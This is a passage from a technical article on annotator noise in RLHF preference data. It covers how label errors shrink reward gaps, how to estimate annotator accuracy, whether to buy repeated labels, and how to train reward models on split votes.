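This share is 1 − 2e times as far from one half as p is. Noise therefore moves every preference towards one half but preserves the order as long as e is below one half. The table shows the effect of a 25% flip rate, with reward gaps from the Bradley-Terry model.

| Careful preference for A | Share of labels for A | True reward gap | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
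| 55% | 52.5% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 75% | 62.5% | 1.10 | 0.51 |
| 95% | 72.5% | 2.94 | 0.97 |
| 99% | 74.5% | 4.60 | 1.07 |

Large gaps shrink most, because A can never receive more than 75% of the labels. Suppose 95% of careful annotators would reject a response for a factual slip and 99% would reject another for dangerous advice. A reward model trained on the noisy labels would score the two almost equally far below a good answer. An order effect, by contrast, shrinks small gaps by the largest proportion.

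Noise also reduces the information in each label. At a 25% flip rate, the signal halves but each label is at least as random as before, so a team needs at least four times as many labels to measure a preference equally well. For a flip rate e, the minimum factor is 1/(1 − 2e)², which is about 1.6 at a 10% flip rate and 25 at 40%.

### Estimating the error rate from agreement

Developers rarely know e, but they can estimate it if some comparisons have two labels. Assume that every comparison has one right answer, and that each annotator gives it with the same probability q = 1 − e, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

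agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

q = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1))/2.

Agreement of 62.5% therefore means that 75% of single labels are right. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) quotes 73% agreement between annotators for InstructGPT, which means that 84% of single labels are right.

The formula requires the agreement rate between two single labels, but papers often report other kinds of agreement. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduces a simulator for testing RLHF methods, reports a human agreement rate of 66%, but this compares one person's label with the majority vote of three others. A majority vote is more reliable than a single label, and allowing for this gives an estimate that 74% of labels are right. Using 66% directly in the formula would give 78%.

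Small samples also make the estimate of q imprecise. If 400 comparisons have two labels each and annotators agree on 62.5% of them, the 95% confidence interval for q runs from about 0.70 to 0.79.

The formula's assumptions are a bigger problem than the sample size. If 75% of people always prefer A and 25% always prefer B, two people agree 62.5% of the time, and the formula gives an error rate of 25% even though no label is wrong. Shared mistakes lower the estimate, because two annotators who believe the same confidently stated falsehood agree, and the formula counts their labels as correct.

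Annotators also look more accurate than they are when some comparisons are harder than others. Suppose everyone judges the same half of the comparisons correctly and guesses on the rest. Agreement is then 75%, which the formula converts to 85% accuracy, although only 75% of the labels are right.

If annotators also judge some comparisons twice, a team can correct for this. Let a be the agreement between different people and s the agreement of people with themselves. If every label is equally likely to depart from its annotator's settled preference, independently of the others, then

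2t − 1 = (2a − 1)/(2s − 1),

where t is how often two people's settled preferences match. With a at 62.5% and s at 68%, the self-agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, t is 85%. Most of the contradictions between people would then come from noise, but they would still really disagree on 15% of comparisons.

### Why the flip rate is not enough

Two datasets can have the same error rate and teach a reward model different things. Take a clear comparison, where careful annotators prefer the better response 95% of the time, and a close one, where they prefer it 55% of the time. If the data contain equal numbers of each, the better response wins this often:

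| Source of error | Clear comparison | Close comparison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 55% |
| 25% of labels flip at random | 72.5% | 52.5% |
| Half of labels on close comparisons flip, no others | 95% | 50% |
| Half of labels go to the first position, order random | 72.5% | 52.5% |
| Half of labels go to the first position, better response always second | 47.5% | 27.5% |

The three middle cases all have a 25% error rate. Errors on close comparisons don't affect the clear ones. Errors caused by position have the same effect as random flips when the responses are shown in random order. If the order depends on quality, position errors can reverse the preference, and collecting more labels would only increase confidence in the wrong answer.

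In practice, annotators probably make more errors when two responses are close in quality, as Sun and colleagues assume in their simulations. The error rate then depends on the responses as well as the annotators. Under their model, with normally distributed quality, annotators who label 67.5% of comparisons correctly would label 77.8% correctly if the responses varied twice as much in quality.

In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) compared kinds of label error at a similar flip rate, using control tasks rather than language models. In LunarLander, a simulated game, a policy learned to land a spacecraft only from comparisons between attempts, without a reward model. The average final score was 262 with correct labels. When about 25% of labels were wrong, it was 258 if the errors fell on near-ties, 250 if they came from position, and 70 if they were independent flips.

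The result for independent flips varied greatly between runs, with a margin of 79 points either way. The result also depended on the algorithm. Yu added a critic, a network that predicts each comparison from the situations the two attempts have already reached. With the critic, the score stayed at about 260 for every kind of error.

Yu attributes the difference to clear comparisons, which independent flips corrupt and near-tie errors do not. This plausibly explains the near-tie result but not the position result. If position decides half of the labels regardless of the outcomes, clear comparisons are corrupted too, and the average signal halves. Yu's proof accounts for the bias that such labels add but not for the preferences they replace, so it is unclear why position errors did so little harm.

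The result for near-ties should not reassure a team whose data consist mostly of near-ties. In another of Yu's experiments, a language model judged the attempts, almost all of which were crashes early in training. The judge chose the better of two similar crashes 53% of the time, barely above chance. Policies trained on its choices landed in 27% of episodes, compared with 92% for policies trained on correct comparisons. The judge was also right on only 78% of pairs of clearly different crashes, so near-ties may not explain the whole shortfall.

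Sun and colleagues found a similar problem with language reward models. They generated ten responses to each prompt and trained on comparisons between the two ranked in the middle. These reward models often failed to select better responses. Two responses drawn at random were, on average, about as close in quality as the middle two, so ordinary preference data may have the same weakness. Performance improved substantially when the simulated annotators compared responses to different prompts, which tend to differ more in quality.

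### Flipping labels on purpose

Two older experiments trained language reward models of up to 7 billion parameters on data with some labels flipped at random. In one, Shen and colleagues used four public datasets and four base models. With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy on held-out comparisons. The researchers call the datasets "extremely noise invariant".

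This measure makes the models look more robust than they are, because guessing already gets 50% right. If a reward model scores 70% with the original labels, guessing would keep 71% of that accuracy. Keeping 78.9% would mean a score of 55%, a loss of about three quarters of the model's advantage over guessing. Keeping 95.4% would mean a score of 67%, a much smaller loss.

The added flips also come on top of errors already in the data. If 25% of the original labels are wrong, flipping 30% at random brings the error rate to 40%, since the factors 1 − 2e, where e is each error rate, multiply (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2). The worst result, 78.9%, was for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, where Shen and colleagues suspect more existing noise.

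Predicted probabilities moved towards 50% as the flip rate rose, as the formula implies. On UltraFeedback, 30% flips also reduced the calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual win rates, from 0.183 to 0.086. The flips added no information about preferences, but on average they have the same effect as training on soft labels of 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 1 and 0, which counteracts overconfidence.

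Dubois and colleagues studied what happens when developers optimise against the reward model. They simulated annotators with 13 combinations of prompts and OpenAI models, and flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human inconsistency. They did this by replacing half of the labels with coin tosses, which match the original label half the time. This also halved the cost of annotation.

They then used the reward model to choose the best of n responses. With no labels flipped, the win rate kept rising as n grew. With 25% flipped, it rose and then fell, although the reward of the chosen responses kept increasing. This is over-optimisation, in which the search finds responses that the reward model overrates. The researchers tested flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and report that 25% was the lowest that produced over-optimisation. Varying the simulated annotators without flipping labels did not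 produce it.

Reward models trained on human labels showed the same rise and fall, which supports noise as a cause. But the simulated labels were noisier than the human ones. A single simulated label differed from the majority of three others 43% of the time, compared with 35% for human labels. Noise also isn't the only factor that determines the result. After reinforcement learning, human evaluators preferred the model trained on human labels to a reference model in 55% of comparisons. They preferred the model trained on noisy simulated labels in only 43%, about the same as before training (44%). The simulated annotators may have had different preferences from people.

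A reward model can pass an accuracy test and still fail when developers optimise against it, because accuracy averages over ordinary comparisons, while best-of-n sampling depends on the few responses with the highest scores. Noise leaves the order of preferences intact only with unlimited labels, a condition that Dubois and colleagues did not meet with 10,000 comparisons.

Error rates from different studies are hard to compare because the damage depends on which labels are wrong. In Sun and colleagues' simulations, error rates ranged from 5% to 38%, and most of the errors were on close comparisons, so their 38% should do less damage than flipping 38% of labels at random.

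### Labels without a stable view

All of these calculations assume that annotators have a preference, which the label may record incorrectly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often don't have one. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that the same person may give unrelated answers months apart. They call such answers non-attitudes. People also construct preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so their answers change with the wording.

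The evidence comes from ratings on a scale of 0 to 100, not from pairwise choices. In PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases where an annotator rated an identical response from the same model twice and gave scores at least 15 points apart. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These shares don't measure how common either is among all labels, because the sample contains only inconsistent ratings. The classification also depends on the researchers' view of which content people could have preferences about.

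An annotator with no opinion may pick the longer response, or the one shown first. If annotators favour longer responses, a reward model would learn a preference for length, and more of these labels would only strengthen it. Random choices would do limited damage, because they would pull preferences towards 50%, like random flips. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an inconsistent annotator can have a real but weak preference, for example by choosing A in 75% of contexts. They are concerned that standard models treat this annotator the same as one who follows a superficial cue.

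### Does filtering remove noise or people?

Researchers split the annotators of PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings for prompts, at the median level of consistency. The more consistent half rated prompts as more harmful, by 13.19 points on average. If the halves contributed equally, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points. The abstract instead gives a shift of over 13 points and describes the removed half as the most inconsistent annotators. According to the abstract, removing them also reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

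The verdicts come from a simulation that repeatedly draws five annotators for each prompt. Drawing only from consistent annotators, rather than from all of them, changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from inconsistent ones changed it on 11. How these counts relate to the 18.6% is unclear.

The measure of inconsistency is the larger problem. For each annotator, Ghafouri and colleagues calculate how much the ratings vary between prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm, and divide that by the variation expected if the prompts were grouped at random. An annotator who rates every self-harm prompt at 90 and every financial-harm prompt at 30 counts as perfectly consistent, while an annotator who rates requests for safety advice differently from requests for a method may score close to 1, the value for random answers.

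Random answers would average about 50, so they could explain part of the gap between the halves. But if the consistent half gave an average rating of 75, about half of the other half's ratings would have to be random to lower its average by 13 points. It seems at least as likely that many of the people removed had stable views, judged each prompt on its details and found fewer prompts harmful. In that case, the filter removes their views as well as random answers.

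Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted inconsistency, so the filter probably doesn't exclude an easily identified group. But people can share a permissive view of harm without sharing a background. A direct test would be to have both halves rate the same prompts again. If the supposedly inconsistent annotators changed their answers more often, the filter would be removing noise. The PluriHarms data can't settle this, because nobody rated the same prompt twice. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is also unknown whether such filtering improves a reward model.

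For new data, they recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. That is enough to identify most people who answer at random, but not to rank the rest. If a team repeats 20 pairwise comparisons per annotator and removes anyone who matches their first answer on fewer than 13, it would wrongly remove 3% of annotators whose true self-agreement is 80% and keep 13% of those who choose at random. The team should also compare the preferences of removed and retained annotators, since even a filter based on true repeats can shift the average preference if one group finds the comparisons harder.

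## More comparisons or more labels per comparison

Repeated labels show how consistent annotators are, but each one uses money that could have gone to a new comparison. With a fixed budget of B = N × K labels, where N is the number of comparisons and K is the number of labels per comparison, tripling K cuts N to a third.

Suppose we have a budget of 12,000 labels, each comparison has one better response, and annotators pick it 75% of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote of three is right when at least two of the votes are, which has a probability of 0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 84.4%. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula. It also proves that if annotators are equally accurate and both answers are equally likely beforehand, no other way of combining the votes finds the right answer more often.

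| Plan | Accuracy after voting | Right | Wrong | Worth in error-free labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 comparisons, 1 label each | 75% | 9,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 4,000 comparisons, 3 labels each | 84.4% | 3,375 | 625 | 1,891 |
| 2,400 comparisons, 5 labels each | 89.6% | 2,152 | 248 | 1,509 |

The last column uses the rough conversion given earlier to estimate how many error-free labels each dataset is worth. It multiplies the number of comparisons by (1 − 2e)², where e is the error rate after voting. By this measure, the dataset with the least accurate labels is the most informative. Nineteen votes per comparison would raise accuracy above 99%, but would leave the team with only 631 comparisons.

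The result holds even when annotators are less accurate. A majority vote of three labels costs three times as much as a single label but carries at most 2.25 times as much information, however inaccurate the annotators are.

### What a repeated label adds

Accuracy describes each training example separately, whereas a reward model learns from all of them together. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, write out what each label contributes under a Bradley-Terry model whose reward is a weighted sum of features. A label adds

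p(1 − p) × xxᵀ

to the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how precisely the data determine the weights. Here x is the difference between the two responses' features, and p is the probability that annotators prefer the first response.

A second label on the same comparison has the same x, so it only provides information about the same reward difference, whereas a new comparison has a different x and can provide information about other features. If the responses in a dataset differ in length but never in politeness, repeating labels will not show how much people value politeness, however many are collected.

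The size of this advantage depends on how many weights the data have to determine. Linear regression is a simpler case that behaves similarly when most preferences are close to even. With D normally distributed features, the average variance of the estimated weights is proportional to

1/(B − K(D + 1)).

With a budget of 12,000 labels, collecting three labels per comparison instead of one raises the variance by 2% for 100 features and 22% for 1,000, and triples it for 3,000. Liu, Shi and Sun's survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B, and 4,000 comparisons cannot determine that many weights by themselves. In practice, pretraining and regularisation make some directions matter much more than others, so the relevant D is smaller, though nobody knows it in advance. If this D is very small and the Bradley-Terry model is correct, repeated labels are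 almost as useful as new comparisons.

### Correlated labels

No reward model predicts every preference correctly, and its mistakes make repeated labels less valuable. Suppose that one response contains a joke that most people enjoy and the model fails to recognise. Three votes on that comparison will all tend to differ from the model's prediction in the same direction. Let c be the correlation that remains between two labels on the same comparison after the model's prediction has accounted for what it can. The average of K such labels has a variance of (1 + (K − 1)c)/K times that of a single label, so the whole dataset is worth

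NK / (1 + (K − 1)c)

independent labels. (Survey statisticians make the same correction when they interview several people from one household.) With N = 4,000, K = 3 and c = 0.3, the effective number is 12,000/1.6 = 7,500.

| Remaining correlation | 12,000 × 1 | 4,000 × 3 | 2,400 × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| 0.1 | 12,000 | 10,000 | 8,571 |
| 0.3 | 12,000 | 7,500 | 5,455 |
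| 1 | 12,000 | 4,000 | 2,400 |

Agreement between annotators gives a rough upper limit for c. If a model explains nothing and display order is random, c is twice the agreement rate minus 1. Annotators who are right 75% of the time agree on 62.5% of comparisons, so c starts at 0.25 and falls as the model improves. At that accuracy, 4,000 comparisons with three labels each are worth at least 8,000 independent labels, or two thirds of the 12,000 collected. A majority vote is worth slightly less (63% in the first table) because it treats 3–0 and 2–1 votes alike.

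So if new comparisons cost nothing and annotators are equally good, one label per comparison is never worse than several. The loss from repetition depends on c and D, and could be anywhere from negligible to severe.

### A theorem with a threshold

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*, studied the same choice for classifiers, with workers of unknown quality. Their algorithm has three steps:

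1. Train a classifier on the raw labels.
2. Compare each worker's labels with the classifier's predictions to estimate how accurate the worker is.
3. Train again, weighting each possible answer by its probability given the labels and the estimated accuracy of the workers who gave them.

The second step works even if no two workers label the same example, provided that each labels enough examples.

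For two classes and a large enough budget, they prove that the classifier's error exceeds the best achievable error by at most a constant times

√K/(1 − 2β) × √(V/B),

plus a similar term for the confidence level. V measures the complexity of the classifier, and β is the average probability that the weighting gives to the wrong answer. More labels per example reduce β but increase √K. Khetan and colleagues conclude that one label per example is optimal when workers are at least 82.5% accurate.

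The annotators with 75% accuracy fall below this threshold. But the theorem only gives an upper bound on the error, and that bound is loose for single labels. When annotators are equally accurate, the weighting doesn't change which classifier minimises the theorem's loss, so the standard bound for noisy labels also applies. That bound has 1 − 2e in the denominator, where the theorem has (1 − 2e)². The table shows the factor that multiplies √(V/B) at 75% accuracy, without constants, and lower values are better.

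| Bound | 1 label | 3 labels | 5 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khetan and colleagues | 4.00 | 3.34 | 3.31 |
| Standard bound, majority vote | 2.00 | 2.52 | 2.82 |

Under the standard bound, single labels are better at any accuracy above chance, so the 82.5% threshold is probably more a product of the proof than a guide to when to repeat labels.

The experiments support this reading. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, a fifth of the simulated workers were always right and the rest guessed, so only about 28% of labels were correct. With a fixed budget, the new algorithm still did best with one label per image. The same was true on ImageNet, with 1.2 million simulated labels and between one and nine labels per image, and on MS-COCO, with 35,000 real crowd labels.

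On CIFAR-10, by contrast, an older method improved as the number of labels per image rose from one to five. It estimates worker quality only from how workers agree with each other, so it needs overlapping labels to tell careful workers from guessers. The repeated labels were useful mainly because they helped identify the guessers, and the new algorithm could identify them without repeated labels.

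### 12,000 single labels against 4,000 triple labels

*Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) tested almost exactly the example above. It used four language datasets that already had several human labels per example and simulated different ways of allocating 12,000 labels. The table shows average scores over three models (two for question answering), with three training runs for each.

| Task | 12,000 × 1 | 4,000 × 3, majority vote | 10,000 × 1, then 1,000 relabelled |
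|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.6 |
| Natural language inference | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.1 |
| Sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 |
| Question answering | 28.6 | 26.9 | 29.2 |

Single labels beat the majority vote in all 11 combinations of task and model. The gaps are small, averaging 1.1 to 1.8 points, and question-answering scores varied by about 4.5 points between runs, so the consistency across models and tasks is more convincing than any one gap.

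The last column shows a compromise. The researchers trained a model on 10,000 single labels, then collected two more labels for each of the 1,000 examples with the largest loss. They took the majority vote on those examples and trained again. This raised scores by 0.1 to 0.7 points over single labels, which is close to the variation between runs. But when they relabelled 1,000 random examples with one of the models, scores were lower on all four tasks than with no relabelling. On the sentiment task, 57% of the high-loss labels differed from the reference answer, and relabelling 2,000 of 8,000 examples worked better than relabelling 1,000 of 10,000.

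Relabelling the examples with the highest loss can remove genuine disagreement from preference data. Suppose that 75% of people prefer concise answers, 25% prefer detailed ones, and everyone labels correctly according to their own preference. A good reward model has its largest losses on the labels from the 25%. If a team buys two more votes for each of those labels and takes the majority of the three, more than half of them will change, and the share of labels for the concise answer will rise from 75% to 89%.

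### Evidence from preference data

Both studies concern classification, where each example usually has a correct answer. Reward modelling differs because many preference comparisons have no correct answer and the model learns from differences between two texts. No published experiment seems to have trained reward models on the same total number of human preference labels while varying K, so the case for single labels rests on theory and on results from other tasks.

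The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's early work on summarisation, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). The researchers recognised that combining several workers' labels would make them more reliable, but they usually collected only one per comparison so they could label more comparisons. They also found that low-confidence labels still helped the reward model, though less than high-confidence ones, and that excluding workers with poorer agreement did not help. Neither result tests repeated labels directly, but both suggest that the reward model gained more from extra comparisons than it lost from extra noise.

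Outside preference data, most results also favour labelling more items over collecting more labels per item. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) predicts how a panel of annotators will vote in three emotion-labelling datasets. On one, IEMOCAP, the first extra vote on an item reduced the prediction loss by 0.583 and the second by 0.221. Spreading a fixed budget over all items beat concentrating it on fewer items in all 15 budget settings, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) similarly reports that human evaluations rank systems more stably when each document is rated once than when half as many documents are each rated twice. *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023) reports mixed results for marking objects in images and leaves open when repetition helps.

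A direct test would need no new labels, because MultiPref already has four per comparison. Researchers could train one model on a single label for each of 8,000 comparisons and another on all four labels for 2,000, then test both on the remaining comparisons. Two of the four labels come from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers, so the single labels should be drawn equally from both groups. *ResponseRank* varied the size of a training set drawn from MultiPref, but always used one label per comparison.

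### When repeated labels are worth buying

Everything so far assumes that new comparisons are free. Let s be the cost of preparing one (the prompt and both responses), as a multiple of the cost of a label. Going from K labels per comparison to K + 1 then gives more effective labels for the same money when

s > K(K + 1)c/(1 − c).

With c = 0.3, a second label is worthwhile if preparing a comparison costs more than 0.86 times as much as a label, and a third if it costs more than 2.6 times as much. With c = 0.1, the thresholds are 0.22 and 0.67. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) estimates that each annotated pair cost $0.10 to $0.70. Two short chatbot responses usually cost less than that to generate, which favours single labels. Expert-written prompts, or responses that take an AI agent hours to produce, can cost far more than a label, which can justify several labels per comparison.

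Sometimes a team can't get more comparisons, whatever it spends. If it has only 4,000 suitable comparisons and c is 0.3, three labels on each give as much information as 7,500 independent labels, nearly twice as much as one label on each. A team that is short of prompts can often make more comparisons by generating new responses to the prompts it has. Four responses to one prompt make six pairs, although only three of the six reward differences are independent.

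Some datasets pair an ordinary response with the best of several candidates, which adds the choice of how many candidates to generate. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends generating more candidates when labels are the bottleneck, and fewer candidates but more comparisons when generation is. The advice for scarce labels needs care because the paper counts three pairwise comparisons to find the best of eight candidates, but a knockout tournament takes seven comparisons over three rounds.

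A larger dataset is not always better if the extra comparisons are worse. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the initial data barely improved the reward model, while adding curated pairs improved it steadily. The case for collecting more comparisons therefore applies only when the new ones resemble the old ones in relevance and label quality. This result doesn't show that repeated labels would have helped, because the curation did much more than collect extra votes.

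Some repeated labelling is justified when a team has both good and poor annotators and can't tell them apart. Giving annotators a modest number of comparisons in common is enough to find those who guess, and the rest of the budget can go on comparisons labelled once.

Teams also need repeated labels to measure disagreement, and the number depends on what they want to estimate. Two labels on each of 1,000 random comparisons give the agreement rate of a whole dataset to within about 3 percentage points. A team needs nearly 100 labels on a single comparison to estimate how people divide on it to within 10 points. Five labels can show that a comparison is contested but cannot distinguish a 60–40 split from a 75–25 one.

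When the goal is to capture disagreement, choosing who labels each item can help. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2024) tests methods that select annotators as well as items. On DICES, a dataset with many annotators per item, these methods needed up to about 40% fewer labels. On two datasets with few annotators per item, they did little better than selecting items alone.

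### Selecting informative comparisons

A team can use its current reward model to choose the comparisons likely to be most informative, instead of labelling random ones. The factor p(1 − p) in the Fisher information is 0.25 for an even split, 0.19 when one response wins 75% of the time and 0.05 when it wins 95% of the time. This favours close comparisons, and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) bases its selection method on the same idea. In simulations, *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) also found that pairs with a small predicted reward gap were the best to label, and that spending more of the budget in early rounds helped.

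But the information also depends on x, so closeness alone isn't enough. Two almost identical responses split the vote evenly and give the model almost no information. In a model with a single feature, the most informative comparison for estimating its weight is one that the better response wins about 92% of the time. With many features, the best comparisons are between responses that are very different but about equally popular.

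Shen and colleagues' method selects such comparisons by choosing each batch to maximise the determinant of the information matrix, a criterion called D-optimality. Once a batch covers one kind of difference, further comparisons of that kind add little to the determinant, so the method selects other kinds. The researchers tested eight selection rules on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, with responses from three language models. D-optimal selection, with or without counting earlier labels, gave the most accurate rankings of test responses for a given number of labels, and its results varied least between runs. It worked better in small batches, with the reward model retrained after each one. Comparing responses to different prompts usually improved efficiency further.

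*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) reports a larger gain from a method that pairs items as in a Swiss chess tournament. After each round, the method matches items whose next result is hardest to predict. In a simulation with 100 items, it used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while a Bradley-Terry model fit to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to beat it. This advantage may not carry over to reward models, because the simulated items had fixed scores and no text, and each appeared in dozens of comparisons, whereas a response in preference data usually appears in one.

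Both 2025 studies and *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* used simulated labels, and the latter acknowledges that it assigned every comparison the same cost. Human annotators probably take longer over close comparisons and make more mistakes on them. The advice to label close pairs may still be compatible with Sun and colleagues' poor results from mid-ranked responses, because a small predicted gap early in training often means that the model hasn't yet learned a difference that people can see.

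These methods need several rounds of labelling. A team that has to send all its comparisons to a vendor at once can still choose them in advance. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) does this for direct preference optimisation and reports better results than common heuristics for the same number of labels.

Adaptive methods can also decide which comparisons to label again. In simulations of crowd labelling, *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling* (2014) found that a good policy gives ambiguous items more labels, but avoids the most ambiguous ones when the budget is small. This is because the number of labels needed rises steeply as annotators approach an even split. Five votes identify the majority's choice about 90% of the time if 75% of annotators favour one response, but the same reliability takes about 160 votes if only 55% do.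 The answer also matters less in the second case because people are nearly indifferent.

### Deciding from a pilot

Since there is no direct evidence to copy a value of K from, a team should measure what it can on its own data. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) offers a precedent. Five different people answered 5% of its queries, which raises the number of labels by a fifth. With a budget of 12,000 labels, a reasonable procedure is:

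1. **Run a pilot.** Draw 400 comparisons at random and collect three labels on each from different annotators, in random order. This uses 1,200 labels, and most of them can go into the training data later.
2. **Estimate c.** Take a reward model that has not trained on the pilot, and subtract its predicted probability from each label (1 or 0). Multiply the remainders for each pair of labels on the same comparison, average the products, and divide by the average squared remainder. A pilot of this size gives a standard error of roughly 0.03.
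3. **Check the annotators.** If some barely agree with anyone else, replace them or keep enough overlap to estimate their accuracy. Before removing anyone, repeat some of their comparisons to see whether they are guessing or have different preferences.
4. **Set K from the costs.** Suppose that c is 0.15 and a label costs $0.50. If a comparison costs $0.05 to prepare, one label is best. If it costs $2, the formula gives five.
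5. **Test the choice.** Spend about half of the budget, then train two versions of the reward model. Give one of them 1,000 labels on new comparisons, and the other 1,000 extra labels on existing ones. Compare them over several training runs on held-out comparisons with reliable labels, because the difference will probably be small.
6. **Spend the rest on whichever helped more.** If the team selects comparisons adaptively, it should still label a random sample of them more than once. Agreement on comparisons chosen for being close says little about agreement in the whole dataset.

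## Training on repeated labels

Suppose three of four annotators chose response A and the fourth chose B. The usual Bradley-Terry loss takes one winner and one loser, so the team has to decide what to do with the dissenting vote. The same question arises in MultiPref, which has four labels for each of its 10,461 comparisons. The labels come from 227 crowdworkers, who gave about 184 each on average. The table shows how five methods would handle these data, ignoring ties.

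| Method | Training rows | Weight of a 3–1 comparison | What the data keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 10,461 at most (2–2 splits have no winner) | 1 | The winner |
| One row per label | 41,844 | 4 | Every vote |
| Soft label | 10,461 | 1, or any weight the team chooses | The share of votes for A (75%) |
| Unanimous comparisons only | Fewer than 10,461 | 0 | The winner, where nobody dissented |
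| Votes weighted by reliability | 10,461 | 1 | An estimated probability that A is the right answer |

The 41,844 rows still contain only 10,461 pairs of texts, so they don't give the model four times as many differences to learn from.

### Separate rows and soft labels

Separate rows and soft labels look different in a training file, but they lead to the same loss. Let d be the reward difference r(A) − r(B), and suppose that k of the K annotators chose A, so that the soft label is s = k/K. The separate rows contribute

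−k log σ(d) − (K − k) log σ(−d) = K × [−s log σ(d) − (1 − s) log σ(−d)].

The expression in brackets is the loss for one row with soft label s. K separate rows are therefore equivalent to one row with soft label s and weight K.

The derivative of this loss with respect to d is K(σ(d) − s), which is zero when σ(d) = s. The best-fitting difference is therefore ln(s/(1 − s)). For votes of 3 to 1, it is ln 3 ≈ 1.10, whether the team uses four rows or one soft label.

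A majority vote changes s from 0.75 to 1. The derivative is then σ(d) − 1, which is negative for every d, so a wider gap always lowers the loss and no finite gap minimizes it. If the model has a gap of 2, which predicts an 88% preference for A, training on the majority label still widens the gap, while training on the soft label narrows it.

Soft labels don't solve this problem for unanimous votes, since a 4–0 vote also gives s = 1. In practice, the gap stays finite because the model must fit many comparisons with the same parameters and developers stop training early.

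The factor K matters only when comparisons have different numbers of labels. If all of them have four, it multiplies the loss by four, which common optimisers such as Adam largely cancel. HelpSteer2-Preference has three to five labels per comparison. With one row per label, a comparison with five labels counts 1.67 times as much as one with three, while with unweighted soft labels they count equally. The best ratio is probably in between, because labels on the same comparison are correlated. The earlier formula for the effective number of labels suggests a weight of K/(1 + (K − 1)c), where c is the correlation that remains after accounting for the model's prediction. With c = 0.3, the weights are 1.9 for three labels and 2.3 for five, a ratio of 1.2.

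### Repeated rows and overfitting

One pass through MultiPref's 41,844 rows trains the model on each pair of texts four times. After two passes, the model has trained on each pair eight times, although the training log will show only two epochs. A large language model can memorise texts repeated this often.

The experiments in *ResponseRank* suggest that training on the same labels for even a few epochs can affect a reward model's performance. With one label per comparison, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model did better on held-out MultiPref comparisons after two epochs than after three. The third epoch improved results on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, mostly in a category that tests whether a response keeps to the prompt. The researchers suspect that the model learned to detect off-topic answers during the extra epoch but also overfitted to other patterns in MultiPref.

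Conflicting rows slow memorisation because no reward difference can fit both a vote for A and a vote for B. But the model can still memorise the vote share, which is a poor estimate when each pair has few votes. If a population splits evenly, four votes will come out 3–1 or 1–3 half the time. The model would then learn a reward gap of 1.10 in favour of the majority choice when the true gap is zero.

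A soft label makes repetition easier to control, because each comparison appears once per epoch and requires one evaluation of each response instead of four. It also avoids spreading contradictory rows across training batches, where they produce opposing updates to the model. If a team uses separate rows, it should count epochs by comparison, stop training when the loss on held-out comparisons starts to rise, and keep all rows for a comparison together in either the training set or the test set.

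### How voting stretches the rewards

Across many similar comparisons, a reward model trained on majority votes has a finite but wrong target. It learns how often a majority of K people chooses A, which is further from 1/2 than how often one person does. Keeping only unanimous comparisons exaggerates the preference more. If each annotator chooses A with probability p, all K choose A with probability p^K and all K choose B with probability (1 − p)^K, so the log-odds among the remaining comparisons are exactly K times the true log-odds. The table shows what the model learns when the true gap is 1.

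| Labels per comparison | Soft label | Majority vote | Unanimous only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.53 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.95 | 5.00 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 2.66 | 9.00 |

If every comparison had the same number of labels, a developer could partly compensate for the stretched reward gaps with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model. The stretching does more harm when the number of labels varies between comparisons. The same preference would then produce a gap of 1 for a comparison with one label and 1.95 for a comparison with five, and later training would put more weight on the second.

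*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) compares training a classifier on all the labels with training it on each item's majority vote. When the paper's model of the annotators is correct, the estimator that uses all the labels becomes calibrated as the number of items grows. The majority-vote estimator still recovers the correct relative weights of the features, but the overall scale of those weights grows in proportion to √K, where K is the number of labels per item.

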